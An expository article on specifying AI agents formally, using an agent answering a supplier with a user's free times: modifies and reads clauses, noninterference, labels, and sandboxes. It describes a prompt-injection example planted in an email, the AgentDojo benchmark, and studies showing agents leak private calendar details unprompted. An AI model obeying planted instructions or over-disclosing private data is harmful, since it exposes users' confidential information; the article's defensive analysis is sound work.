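# Read footprints, noninterference and information flow in AI agent specifications

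## What a modifies clause leaves open: an agent, a private calendar and an outsider

A formal specification is an exact statement of what a program must do, which a person or a tool can check the program against. It normally has a precondition, which must hold before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. Many specification languages add a frame condition, which limits the state an operation may access. The most common frame condition is the modifies clause, which lists the only locations the operation may change.

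Computer scientists devised these clauses for ordinary code, but they apply just as well to AI agents, in which a language model reads and acts on a user's email, calendar and files. A user can write a modifies clause that forbids the agent to delete a calendar entry while answering an email. The clause does not restrict which entries the agent reads or what it tells other people about them. To specify those restrictions, researchers have tried lists of what a program may read, labels that travel with data, and norms about who may learn what, among other methods. All of these are harder to get right than a modifies clause, even for a task as small as sending someone a list of free times.

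### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, some tools and a loop that connects them. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the application sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the tools, which are functions such as read_calendar or send_email. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with arguments of its choosing. If the model requests a call, the application runs it, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer.

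In their notation a tool f is a function

⟦f⟧ : D × str* → D × str

which takes the current datastore (an element of D) and a list of text arguments, and returns a new datastore and a text result. The inbox, the outbox and the calendar are all parts of the datastore. The model has no direct contact with any of them. In the simplest kind of agent its input is the whole conversation, at every step, so a line that a tool fetched at the start can still shape an email the model writes much later.

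Specifications for agents follow the pattern for code. In *Soteria* (2026), a system for verifying an agent's plans and enforcing rules while it runs, each tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. Success at a task is defined as a condition on the final state of the environment. *Soteria* also has rules about the sequence of calls. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking it up. A tool that only reads leaves the environment unchanged, so checking the final state alone cannot reveal whether the agent used it.

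### The frame problem

Preconditions and postconditions can leave open what else a method changes, even in very simple programs. The tutorial for OpenJML, a tool that verifies Java code, gives an example with two counters. A method increment1 has the postcondition that counter1 is one higher than before. A test program sets both counters to 0, calls increment1 and asserts that counter2 is still 0. The code of increment1 never touches counter2, but the verifier cannot prove the assertion because it uses only the method's specification to check the call, and the postcondition does not mention counter2.

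Adding "counter2 is unchanged" fixes this case, but nobody can add such a statement for every variable in a large program, some of which are not visible inside the method. This is called the frame problem, a name from early AI work on the logic of action, where n actions and m changeable facts could require up to mn statements that a given action does not change a given fact. *"And nothing else"*, by Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, describes the same problem in specifications of procedures, which had no way to express that a procedure changes only what its author lists.

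A modifies clause fills the gap. Once increment1 has a clause that lists counter1, the verifier takes every other location as unchanged and the assertion about counter2 goes through. Engel, Roth and colleagues, in *Verification of Modifies Clauses in Dynamic Logic with Non-rigid Functions*, give the exact condition. A location is a place that holds a value, such as a field of a particular object. Leaving aside a program's own local variables, the program respects a modifies clause M if, for every run from a state s that meets the precondition to a final state s′, and for every location l,

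s(l) ≠ s′(l) implies l ∈ M,

where the starting state fixes which locations M refers to. The condition concerns only which locations end up different. What the program writes into a listed location is a matter for the postcondition. Dafny, the language that Leino, in *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, uses to teach program verification, also has a reads clause, which lists the locations a function may read.

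### Ana's calendar

Ana asks her agent to answer an email from Ben, a supplier, with the times she is free on Tuesday. Her calendar divides the day from 9:00 to 17:00 into 16 half-hour slots. A team meeting takes up 10:00 to 11:00, and from 14:00 to 15:00 there is an entry with the title "Hospital visit". The other 12 slots are free. A reasonable specification of the task looks like this:

```
requires  the inbox holds an email from Ben asking for Ana's free times on Tuesday
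modifies  outbox
ensures   the outbox holds one new message, addressed to Ben,
          and the slots it offers are exactly the free slots in the calendar
```

The agent reads Ben's email, calls read_calendar for Tuesday and gets back all 16 slots with their titles. It could then write the reply "I am free on Tuesday 9:00–10:00, 11:00–14:00 and 15:00–17:00." It could also add "I have a hospital visit at 14:00."

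The reply that names the hospital visit meets the specification, just as the plain one does. There is one new message, it goes to Ben, and it offers the 12 free slots. Only the outbox has changed. The modifies clause only lists which locations may change, so once the outbox is listed, the clause allows it to hold any text.

Ana could tighten the postcondition by forbidding the words "hospital visit". That would still allow "I'm seeing my surgeon at two", so she would have to keep adding forbidden phrases. This is the frame problem again, except that she would be endlessly listing what the reply does not reveal instead of which variables do not change. She could also prescribe the exact text, as a template with gaps for the times. That works well for a task this narrow, but it leaves the language model nothing to write, and it fails if Ben also asks whether Ana would rather meet at his office.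 Ana wants the reply to be the same whether the entry's title is "Hospital visit" or "Lunch". Computer scientists call this requirement on pairs of runs noninterference.

### Writes that an outsider can observe

Ben can read what goes into the outbox, unlike what goes into a private notes file, and a modifies clause does not record this difference. A disclosure is a write to a place that some outside party can observe, such as an email, a web request or a shared file. Some disclosures do not look like writes. Costa and colleagues point out that a search of the public web may have publicly observable effects, such as an entry in a website's analytics. If Ana's agent looks up parking near the hospital for Tuesday at 14:00, the search engine's operator can learn of the visit even though nothing in Ana's own datastore changes.

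Engel and colleagues' condition compares the start of a run with its end. An agent could publish a link to Ana's calendar and withdraw it a minute later. The run would respect "modifies outbox" because the sharing settings would finish as they began, even though anyone with the link could have copied the calendar in the meantime. Engel and colleagues allow temporary changes because the caller of a method cannot observe them, which is true of a sequential Java program but not of a web page. OpenJML is stricter and forbids a method from assigning to an unlisted location at all, even to write back the value already there. That rule would forbid publishing the link, but it would still allow the hospital sentence, since the clause lists the outbox.

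Agents do send replies like the one that mentions the hospital visit. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests, 23 of them about sharing calendar availability with a client, a vendor, an intern or a peer. None of the scenarios involves an attack on the agent. Each lists items the message must include and items it must leave out, and the paper scores the two lists separately, so a message can both complete the task and leak. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%.

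Those models were current in May 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios likely to provoke leaks, so their figures can be used to compare agents but not to estimate how often deployed agents leak. The weak association between the two scores across the 15 agents matters more to specification writers. A postcondition checks whether the agent completed the task, which is a poor guide to whether it kept other information private.

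*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) found that over-disclosure in office work was highest in tickets, and was also much higher in handoffs and comments than in backend records. An agent that handles tickets needs permission to write to them, so its modifies clause would have to list these locations.

### Planted instructions

An attacker can make this worse through prompt injection, by planting instructions in text that the agent's tools will fetch, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. Ben's email could end with a line asking the assistant to paste in the full calendar entries for Tuesday. A reply that included them would still go to Ben, offer the right slots and change only the outbox.

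*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such attacks, with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, Slack, travel booking and banking. It combines these tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900. After each run, fixed functions check the state of the environment to determine whether the agent did what the user asked and whether the attacker succeeded. AgentDojo therefore records a leak when the leak is the attacker's goal, but it has no separate score for private details that an agent reveals unprompted.

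### Labels on data

Confining the agent to certain files and tools does not solve Ana's problem, because her agent needs the calendar. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a sandbox controls whether an agent has access to information, and that another mechanism has to constrain how the agent uses it. For this it proposes information flow control, which attaches labels to data and follows them through the system.

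Costa and colleagues use labels with two parts. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data, and the integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, depending on where the data came from. When the agent derives something from several sources, the result gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. For sets of readers, the join is the intersection, since people may read the result only if they may read everything that went into it. For integrity, one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. A set of labels with an ordering and joins of this kind is called a lattice (strictly a join-semilattice, since a full lattice also has a greatest lower bound for every pair).

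Suppose that Ana made her calendar entries herself and that only she may read them. Ben's email comes from outside, and both she and Ben may read it. A reply that draws on both then has the label

({Ana}, trusted) ⊔ ({Ana, Ben}, untrusted) = ({Ana} ∩ {Ana, Ben}, untrusted) = ({Ana}, untrusted).

Under one of Costa and colleagues' rules for outgoing messages, every reader of the channel must be among the permitted readers of the content. Ben is not in the set {Ana}, so the application refuses to send the email. This blocks the hospital sentence without a list of forbidden words, but it also blocks the plain reply, because the free times come from the calendar too.

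A developer can let the times through and hold back the titles by dividing the work between two models. Costa and colleagues trace this arrangement to Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern. A planning model calls the tools but receives only the names of variables that hold their results. A quarantined model reads the contents but cannot call tools, and the developer can force its output into a fixed format. For Ana's task, the format could be 16 yes-or-no values, one for each slot, with no field for a title. The application then turns the values into the list of times in the reply. The values still carry the label of the calendar they came from, so someone has to approve releasing them to Ben, who then learns that Ana is busy from 14:00 to 15:00.

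## Listing what an agent may read

The simplest way to stop an agent from revealing something is to stop it from reading it. Ana's specification already lists what her agent may change while it answers Ben. She can add a second list:

```
reads     Ben's email, Tuesday in the calendar
modifies  outbox
```

An operation's read footprint is the set of locations it reads, and a reads clause limits this set. Suppose Ana's inbox also holds a letter from the hospital with a diagnosis, and the reads clause doesn't list that letter. If the application refuses every read outside the clause, the agent cannot copy from the letter, whatever the model outputs. Even if Ben planted an instruction to quote the letter and the model followed it, the call to fetch the letter would fail.

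### The case for a list

This guarantee does not depend on the model. Ana does not need to know how often the model leaks or how easily an attacker can fool it, and she can switch models without checking anything again. But the guarantee only covers which locations the agent can read, so the agent could still find the diagnosis if she had pasted it into the notes of Tuesday's calendar entry.

A reads clause is also easy to check. Write A(r) for the set of locations that the agent reads in a run r. The run respects a reads clause R if

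A(r) ⊆ R.

A log of that one run is enough to decide this. The application can also check each read before it happens and stop the first forbidden one. Ana also wants the reply to be the same whether the entry's title is "Hospital visit" or "Lunch". That is much harder to check because the log does not record what the agent would have written with a different calendar.

Finally, people can audit a list of permitted reads before the agent starts, and their mistakes tend to be safe. If Ana forgets to include something the task needs in a reads clause, the agent cannot reach it, the task fails and she notices, whereas a list of forbidden phrases leaks whatever its author forgot.

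### Reads clauses in Dafny

Reads clauses in program verification have a different purpose, which is to show that a fact survives a change made elsewhere. The dafny-lang community's *Dafny Reference Manual* explains this with two arrays, one of which is sorted. In Dafny a function computes a value and has no side effects, and a function that tests for sortedness could look like this:

```
predicate Sorted(a: array<int>)
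  reads a
{ forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j] }
```

When the program writes to the other array, b, the verifier has to work out whether a is still sorted. The function reads only a, and the write changes only b, which is a different array, so Sorted(a) has the same value as before. If the function could read anything, the verifier would have to assume that any write might have changed that value.

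Both functions and methods can have reads clauses, but the defaults differ. A function without a reads clause may not read any changeable memory, while a method without one may read everything. Methods must still list what they modify. According to the manual, the main reason to restrict a method's reads is concurrency, because a method that neither reads nor writes shared state cannot race with another method running at the same time.

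Some of Dafny's other rules make sense for tracking change but would be strange in a rule about secrets. Reads clauses cover only the changeable part of the heap, the memory that a program reaches through references. A function can read a password in a constant field without listing it, because a constant never changes and so cannot invalidate an earlier conclusion. Values passed directly as arguments are also exempt. An agent's conversation reaches the model as an argument, so a Dafny-style reads clause on the model call could be empty even if the conversation contained the entire calendar. For an agent, the list therefore has to apply to the tools that fetch the data.

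### Two cells

Banerjee, Naumann and Nikouei (2018), in *A Logical Analysis of Framing for Specifications with Pure Method Calls*, work out the same reasoning as a formal logic. Their first example is a class Cell, each object of which holds an integer. The method get returns the integer and set replaces it. Apart from the comments and the order of the first two lines, the program is theirs:

```
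d := new Cell;
c := new Cell;
c.set(5);              // c.get() = 5 holds here
d.set(6);              // changes d only
assert c.get() = 5;
```

Proving the assertion requires knowing what `get` reads and what `set` writes. Banerjee and colleagues express these reads and writes as effects. The effect `rd x` permits reading the variable `x`, and `wr x` permits writing it. Similarly, `rd G‘f` permits reading the field `f` of every object in the set `G`, and `wr G‘f` permits writing it.

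If each cell keeps its integer in a field called value, get could have the effect rd self.value, and set could have the effect wr self.value. The call c.get() would then read c.value, and d.set(6) would write d.value, which is a different location. This works, but it ties the specification to one way of storing the number, so a programmer who later wanted to hold very large numbers in a list of arrays would have to change the specification.

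The paper therefore gives each cell an additional field, foot, which exists only for the proof and holds the set of objects that make up the cell. The effects become

get: rd self.foot‘any  set: wr self.foot‘any

where "any" stands for all fields. An invariant requires that every cell x belongs to x.foot, and that for any two different cells x and y,

x.foot # y.foot,

meaning that the two sets have no object in common.

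The proof now goes as follows. The formula c.get() = 5 depends on the variable c and on c.foot‘any. The call d.set(6) may write d.foot‘any. From these two effects the logic computes a formula, called a separator, that guarantees that the reads and the writes do not overlap. Here it comes to

c.foot # d.foot,

and this is the proof obligation. The verifier has to establish it at the point just before d.set(6). Two separate "new" commands created c and d, so they are different cells, and the invariant then gives the separator. The frame rule allows any formula to carry over a call if the formula's reads are disjoint from the call's writes, so c.get() is still 5.

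If the second line were c := d, both names would refer to the same cell. The separator would then be false and the proof would rightly fail, since c.get() would return 6.

The programmer in this example wants a fact about c to remain true, and nothing is secret. Banerjee and colleagues leave out the reads of set in their examples because they have no need to limit what a state-changing method reads. An agent's send_email is also a state-changing method, but Ana does care what goes into it. Banerjee and colleagues' logic can express read effects for such methods, but it defines them by comparing two runs. A method that reads an unlisted location and ignores the value therefore still meets the definition, even though A(r) is no longer inside the list.

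### Least privilege for coding agents

In computer security, the usual reason for an access list is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Permissions* applies it to Codex, the company's coding agent, which runs commands on a developer's computer. The developer writes a named profile of what those commands may read, write and reach over the network. A strict one for a project could look like this:

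```
[permissions.strict]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.strict.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"         # no reads anywhere on disk, except
":minimal" = "read"      # common tools such as those in /usr/bin

[permissions.strict.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"      # inside the project, no files of secrets
```

The first line makes the project folder readable and writable. The second block closes the rest of the disk but leaves the project open, because narrower rules override broader ones. For the same reason, the last rule can close some files within the project. Even a list this short takes some care to audit. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to expand the last pattern into actual files before the sandbox starts. It does this only down to a depth that the developer sets, so it could miss a secrets file in a deeper folder.

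Developers have to ask for this strictness. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can do, and the standard sandboxes for coding agents restrict reading much less than writing. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, writes that Codex by default can read files "almost anywhere" but write only in the workspace. As of October 2026, Anthropic documents a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Claude Code.

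| | Claude Code, with its sandbox on | Codex, running locally |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | the whole computer, except certain denied directories | files almost anywhere |
| Writing | the working directory, a temporary directory and any others the user adds | the workspace, including temporary directories |
| Network | no domains at first; new ones need approval | off |

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When turned on, it restricts shell commands but not the agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. Denying the sandbox access to a directory therefore does not stop the file-reading tool from reading it. Credential files are also readable by default. A setting that blocks shell commands from reading the user's files outside the working directories is available, but the user has to turn it on.

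Reads are this loose because nobody knows in advance what a coding agent will need. OpenAI considered AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for applications that can declare their needs up front. Wiesen explains that it did not suit Codex, which runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs the model picks. Later, OpenAI moved the agent's commands to a separate Windows account to get better control of the network. That account could not read the developer's profile folder, so OpenAI had to grant it read access to that folder and several others to keep the read footprint large.

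Both companies rely on network limits to make up for this. If a command can read a private key but cannot send it anywhere, the key is reasonably safe from outsiders. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that both kinds of limit are necessary. An agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, if it had no network limits, and could tamper with the system to get network access if it had no file limits. This argument holds for the sandboxed commands but does not cover the agent's own model. In Codex the model runs in the cloud, so anything a command prints into the conversation leaves the computer anyway.

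OpenAI also has a stricter arrangement for Codex in the cloud. According to *Agent approvals & security*, the secrets that a developer configures there are available during setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. The list view works best in cases like this, because the setup scripts can use a password to install software and no later instruction can get the agent to reveal it.

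Network lists have their own weakness, which is that a domain is a coarse unit. OpenAI runs Codex internally with lists of expected and blocked destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for leaks. An attacker can have an account there too, so data sent to an allowed domain may still reach them. By default, Claude Code's network filter checks only the hostname and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it cannot distinguish an ordinary upload from one that contains a stolen key.

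### Read-only and read-write sites

An agent in a web browser has a similar problem, because the user may be logged in to a bank, a mail service and a dozen shops at once. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's answer, Agent Origin Sets. An origin is, roughly, a website. Chrome is to keep two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and on read-writable origins it may also click and type. If a page embeds a frame, such as an advertisement, from an origin in neither set, Chrome does not show the frame to the model.

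The planning model can propose a new origin, but a separate gating function has to approve it as relevant to the task. This function does not see web content, so a malicious page cannot pass instructions to it directly. The arrangement suits a browser because the user would struggle to list the necessary sites in advance. However, the list is somewhat harder to audit because a model helps write it during the task.

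Origin sets go further than a plain reads clause because they also let data from readable origins pass only to writable ones. If the agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a basket at a supermarket, the recipe can reach the supermarket but the basket's contents cannot reach the recipe site. Parker also describes a check against leaks through web addresses. When the agent opens a page to read it, the model could put private information into the address, so Chrome restricts addresses that the model generates to known public ones.

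Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not yet distinguish read-only sites. Other browser agents have also had trouble keeping sites separate. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrates an attack on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, that lets one site steal data from another.

### The calendar is on the list

The main objection to all of these lists is that they do not restrict what an agent does with the data it may read, such as the Tuesday calendar entries that Ana's agent needs and must therefore be allowed to read.

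The run that ends in the plain reply and the run that ends in "I have a hospital visit at 14:00" both read Ben's email and Tuesday's calendar and write to the outbox. They have the same set A(r) and the same set of changed locations, so any check that uses only these two sets must accept both runs or reject both. Shortening the list does not help, because neither run could happen without the calendar.

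Origin sets have the same limit. If Ana's calendar is a read-only origin and her webmail is a read-writable one, the agent may move data from the calendar to the webmail. It has to do this to send her free times, but it can send the title the same way. Chrome's agent is also supposed to ask the user before it sends a message, so Ana could catch the hospital sentence herself, but the origin sets would not block it.

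Lists are still useful despite this objection. They protect the letter from the hospital, Wednesday's appointments and everything else the task does not involve, which is most of the private data when the task is narrow and the store is large. But the data the agent may read is often the most likely to leak, because it is already in the model's context when it writes the message.

### A tool that returns only free or busy

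Defenders of lists can fairly reply that "the calendar" is too large an item to list. A developer could replace read_calendar with free_busy, a tool that uses ordinary code instead of a quarantined model and returns one yes-or-no value for each half-hour slot. For Tuesday, the model would get 16 values and no titles, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible answers. If the tool ignores titles, its answer is the same whether Ana is at the hospital or at lunch. The original guarantee then holds again, because the model cannot reveal a title it never received.

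Claude Code does something comparable with credentials. If the user chooses to mask a credential, the commands that the agent runs receive only a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real value when a request goes to a host that the user has approved, so a command can log in without reading the credential.

In both cases the boundary has moved into a tool. Someone has to write free_busy, and the tool itself still has access to the whole calendar, so Ana now depends on its code and not on the model's discretion. That is a good trade, since the code is short and a verifier can check it. Dafny's reads clauses can name single fields, so the central test of whether an entry covers a time t could be:

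```
function Covers(e: Entry, t: int): bool
  reads e`start, e`end
{ e.start <= t < e.end }
```

If the title is an ordinary mutable field, Dafny will reject any version of this function that reads it. Here a reads clause protects a secret, though Dafny's designers intended such clauses for another use.

A tool like free_busy is useful only for the questions its developer expected. If Ben asks whether Ana would rather meet at his office, the agent may need to know where her other appointments are, and free_busy doesn't return locations. The developer can add a tool for locations, then another for travel times, but has to decide each time what an outsider could learn from the result. An assistant that handles many kinds of request will end up with many such tools or go back to using read_calendar.

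Sometimes the tool must read the sensitive field even to answer the narrow question. Suppose Ana puts "HOLD" in the title of entries she would give up for a real meeting, and wants the agent to offer those slots to Ben. The tool has to read the titles to work out which slots are free, so its reads clause must include them. A faulty version that returned the titles themselves would satisfy the same clause.

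## Noninterference: a read footprint as a claim about two runs

Ana objects to the hospital sentence because the title of a calendar entry affected what Ben received. She would not mind if the agent loaded the title and ignored it. A read footprint can therefore also mean the locations on which a program's results depend, whether or not the program accesses others.

Banerjee and colleagues give a small program for which the two meanings differ:

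```
x := 0;
y := x
```

The second line reads x, so an access list has to include it. But the result does not depend on x's starting value, because y always ends up as 0. In an ordinary deterministic program, a location that the program never reads cannot affect what it computes. An access list is therefore a safe way to limit dependence, though a crude one for an agent that has to load the whole calendar.

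The claim that y does not depend on x is about what would have happened if x had started with another value, so a definition has to compare two runs.

### Two calendars

Take a command and a set R of locations. Start the command in two states, s and t, that agree on every location in R and may differ anywhere else. Suppose that both runs end, the first in s′ and the second in t′. Banerjee and colleagues' condition is that

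s′(l) = t′(l) for every location l that the first run wrote or newly allocated.

The command reads only R, in the dependence sense, if this holds for every such pair of starting states that meet the precondition. Here "wrote" means that a location's value at the end differs from its value at the start. The condition leaves out locations that the first run did not write, since those outside R may have differed from the start. It must also hold with the two runs swapped, so it covers the second run's writes too. The two runs may place new objects at different memory addresses, so the full definition matches up the addresses.

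Suppose each half-hour slot in Ana's calendar has a free-or-busy mark and a title. Let R contain Ben's email, the 16 marks for Tuesday and the outbox, but not the titles. The outbox is in R because the agent adds its message to whatever is already there. Now suppose the agent runs twice, on calendars that differ only in the 14:00 title, which is "Hospital visit" in one and "Lunch" in the other.

An agent that sends the plain list of free times leaves the same outbox in both runs, so it passes. An agent that adds "I have a hospital visit at 14:00" in one run and "I have lunch at 14:00" in the other fails. So does an agent that writes "I'm seeing my surgeon at two", since it would not write that about lunch. (This assumes a deterministic agent. A language model that samples its words can reply differently to the same calendar, so for such a model the comparison has to be between the probabilities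 of the replies.)

If R excludes the marks, the whole calendar is secret. Ana has 12 free slots on her real Tuesday, and would have 14 if she were also free from 14:00 to 15:00. Her postcondition requires the agent to offer exactly the free slots, so its message must differ between the two calendars. Noninterference requires the same message for both, so no agent can satisfy both requirements. Strict noninterference therefore forbids this task and any other that involves telling an outsider something about private data. Putting the marks back into R removes the contradiction, but it also means deciding that Ben may learn them, and the definition does not specify who may make that decision.

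### Runs that never end

For deterministic programs, Banerjee and colleagues note, their condition is a simple form of what researchers call termination-insensitive noninterference. If either run fails to end, the condition requires nothing. This program therefore passes:

```
while title = "Hospital visit" do nothing;
send the plain reply
```

Ben gets a reply only if Ana is not at the hospital, so he learns one bit about the title from whether a reply arrives. A program that emailed him every title and then looped forever would also pass, because it has no final state to compare.

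That gap is tolerable for a program whose results nobody sees until it finishes. It matters more for an agent, which may send emails partway through a run and then crash or run out of steps.

### Deleting one user's commands

The original definition of noninterference does take account of what people see along the way. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a system as a machine with a set U of users, a set S of states and a set C of commands. Two functions describe its behaviour:

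do : S × U × C → S  out : S × U → Out

The first gives the new state after a user issues a command, and the second gives what a user sees in a given state. Let w be a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it. Write view(w, u) for what user u sees after the machine has carried out w from its initial state, and w − G for the same sequence with all the commands of a group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

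view(w, u) = view(w − G, u) for every w and every u in G′.

Nobody in G′ can tell whether G did anything. The equation must hold for every sequence, including the opening part of any longer one, so it covers each intermediate output. The model has no programs that hang, because "do" is a function that always yields a next state.

Goguen and Meseguer also allow the deletion to cover only certain commands, which is what Ana needs. Suppose she has one command to book a slot and another to give it a title, and Ben has a command that asks for her free times. The requirement is that Ana, using the title command, does not interfere with Ben. Take the sequence

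(Ana, book 14:00), (Ana, title 14:00 "Hospital visit"), (Ben, ask).

Ben must see the same reply with or without the middle command. This also applies to the sequence with "Lunch" in the middle. Both replies must match the reply for an untitled entry, so they must match each other. This is the same comparison of two calendars as before.

A security policy, in their sense, is a set of such assertions. A military secrecy policy has one assertion for each pair of levels: users at the higher level or above do not interfere with users at the lower level or below. Assertions can be very strict. If the commands that create, change and delete a certain file do not interfere with a user, and the file did not exist at the start, the system must always tell that user that the file does not exist.

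They exclude some leaks, including what people infer from information they are allowed to have. If Ben learns that Ana is busy at 14:00 every Tuesday, he may guess that she is having a course of treatment, but the agent has still respected the policy.

### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, had already approached the problem from the other direction, by asking which movements of data a program may make. Every storage location gets a security class. A relation A → B holds if information in class A may flow into class B, and an operation ⊕ gives the class of a result computed from data of two classes. An assignment b := f(a₁, …, aₙ) is secure if

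class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Denning derives the structure of the classes from consistency. A program that runs "b := a; c := b" has in effect run "c := a", so a system that permits the first should permit the second, and the flow relation must be transitive. It would be absurd to permit "c := a + b" and forbid "c := a", because the sum is a copy of a whenever b is 0. The class of a combination must therefore be at least as restrictive as the class of each part. If a and b may each flow into c, a program can move both there and multiply them, so their combination must be allowed in c too. Together these conditions make ⊕ the join.

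Denning also assumes that there are finitely many classes and a lowest class, suitable for constants. The classes then form a full lattice, with greatest lower bounds as well as joins. In one of the paper's examples, the classes are sets of categories such as medical, financial and criminal. Medical information may flow only into locations whose class includes "medical". Under this scheme, the title "Hospital visit" could not flow into an outbox that has no categories.

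### Explicit and implicit flows

To apply the lattice, a checker has to find every flow in a program, and some of them are easy to miss. An explicit flow copies a value or computes with it:

```
t := title;
reply := "I have this at 14:00: " + t
```

An implicit flow passes information through the choice of what to do. Suppose Ben has asked whether Ana would like to meet at his office:

```
reply := "Your office is fine.";
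if title = "Hospital visit" then reply := "Let's talk by phone."
```

The reply contains no part of the title, but if Ben knows how the program works, he can tell from the reply whether Ana has a hospital visit. When the title is "Lunch", the second line assigns nothing, and he still learns that the title is not "Hospital visit". Denning stresses that information flows from the condition to the variable whether or not the assignment happens.

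Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, used the lattice to define a check that a compiler can make before a program runs. For each assignment, the compiler verifies that the class of the right-hand side may flow into the variable on the left. For each "if" or "while", it verifies that the class of the condition may flow into every variable that the body could change. One comparison with the greatest lower bound of those variables' classes covers them all. If the title is private and the reply is public, the compiler rejects both of the programs above.

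The price is that it also rejects some harmless programs. Denning and Denning give this one, for a policy that forbids only flows from z to y:

```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

The compiler counts the assignment even though it never runs. Some errors of this kind are unavoidable, because an exact check would have to decide whether "if f(x) halts then y := 0" ever reaches its assignment, and no algorithm can decide this for every f.

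### Why watching one run is not enough

A program respects a modifies clause if each of its runs does, so a monitor can check each run separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such a requirement a trace property, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. Access control is a trace property, and so is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file.

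Noninterference is not. Consider three agents that answer Ben's question about his office:

| | Title is "Hospital visit" | Title is "Lunch" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | "Your office is fine." | "Your office is fine." |
| Agent B | "Let's talk by phone." | "Let's talk by phone." |
| Agent C | "Let's talk by phone." | "Your office is fine." |

Agents A and B do not reveal the title, while Agent C does. But each of Agent C's two runs is also a run of Agent A or Agent B. A monitor that sees one run at a time therefore cannot stop Agent C without blocking at least one run that is harmless in Agent A or Agent B.

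Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of permitted systems, each of which is a set of traces. A system satisfies a trace property if all its traces belong to the property, and it satisfies a hyperproperty if its set of traces is a member. Removing options that a specification leaves open therefore never breaks a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty. In their example, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, at random, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A programmer who implements it by always outputting the secret has only removed options, but the implementation always reveals the secret. Similarly, a specification that lets Ana's agent pick either reply to Ben permits Agent C.

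A monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule. A ban on all network writes after a file read is sufficient to stop Agent C, but it would also stop Ana's plain reply. A finer monitor puts labels on variables and updates them as the program runs. Denning shows how such a monitor can fail, with a program that comes from Fenton's earlier work. Let a be private and say whether Ana has a hospital visit:

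```
b := false;  c := false;
if not a then c := true;
if not c then b := true
```

The monitor labels a variable private if the program assigns to it under a condition that involves private data.

| a | c after the second line | b at the end |
|---|---|---|
| true | false, public | true, public |
| false | true, private | false, public |

Whether a is true or false, b ends up equal to a and still has a public label. If a is true, the program skips the assignment to c, so the monitor never marks c as private. The assignment to b then depends only on c, which is still labeled public. If a is false, the program skips the assignment to b, so b keeps its public label.

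In Denning's remedy, the compiler finds the variables that each branch could change and inserts instructions that raise their labels even when the program skips the branch. This requires the program's text. A monitor that records only which tools a language model called has no list of the other calls the model might have made.

Fixed labels avoid this problem because the monitor can stop the program at the first forbidden assignment. But stopping it can also leak information. Denning describes a program that reveals a secret number x to its owner by deliberately causing x violations, which the owner counts in the record of aborted operations.

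Another approach, secure multi-execution, changes the runs instead of checking them, by running one copy of the program for each security level. *Secure multi-execution through static program transformation* (Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, 2012) builds this into the program's code. For Ana, one copy would see blank titles and write to Ben, while the other would see the real titles and write only to her private notes. The message to Ben could not depend on the real titles because the copy that wrote it never received them.

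### Self-composition

With the program's text available, a verifier can also prove the requirement about two runs directly. It needs no special logic for this. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, reduce the problem to an ordinary proof about one longer program, which consists of the original followed by a copy with every variable renamed. For the program that answers Ben's question, the result looks like this:

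```
assume email = email' and busy = busy';

reply  := "Your office is fine.";
if title  = "Hospital visit" then reply  := "Let's talk by phone.";

reply' := "Your office is fine.";
if title' = "Hospital visit" then reply' := "Let's talk by phone.";

assert reply = reply'
```

The first line makes the two copies agree on what Ben may learn about. It does not mention the titles, so they can take any values. A verifier will fail to prove the assertion, and can report a counterexample in which title is "Hospital visit" and title' is "Lunch". Without the "if" lines, the proof would succeed immediately. *Lazy Self-composition for Security Verification* (2018) starts from the same construction, with equal public inputs, unconstrained secrets and a check that the public outputs match.

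Self-composition is also more precise than a check on classes. Reid's *Secure information flow by self composition*, a set of notes on the method's first publication in 2004, gives the example "output := secret; output := 0". Type systems for information flow reject this program because of the first assignment, but analyzing the doubled program shows that the output is always 0. However, checking the doubled program may be undecidable, and it is not obvious how to build a proof for a large program from proofs about its parts.

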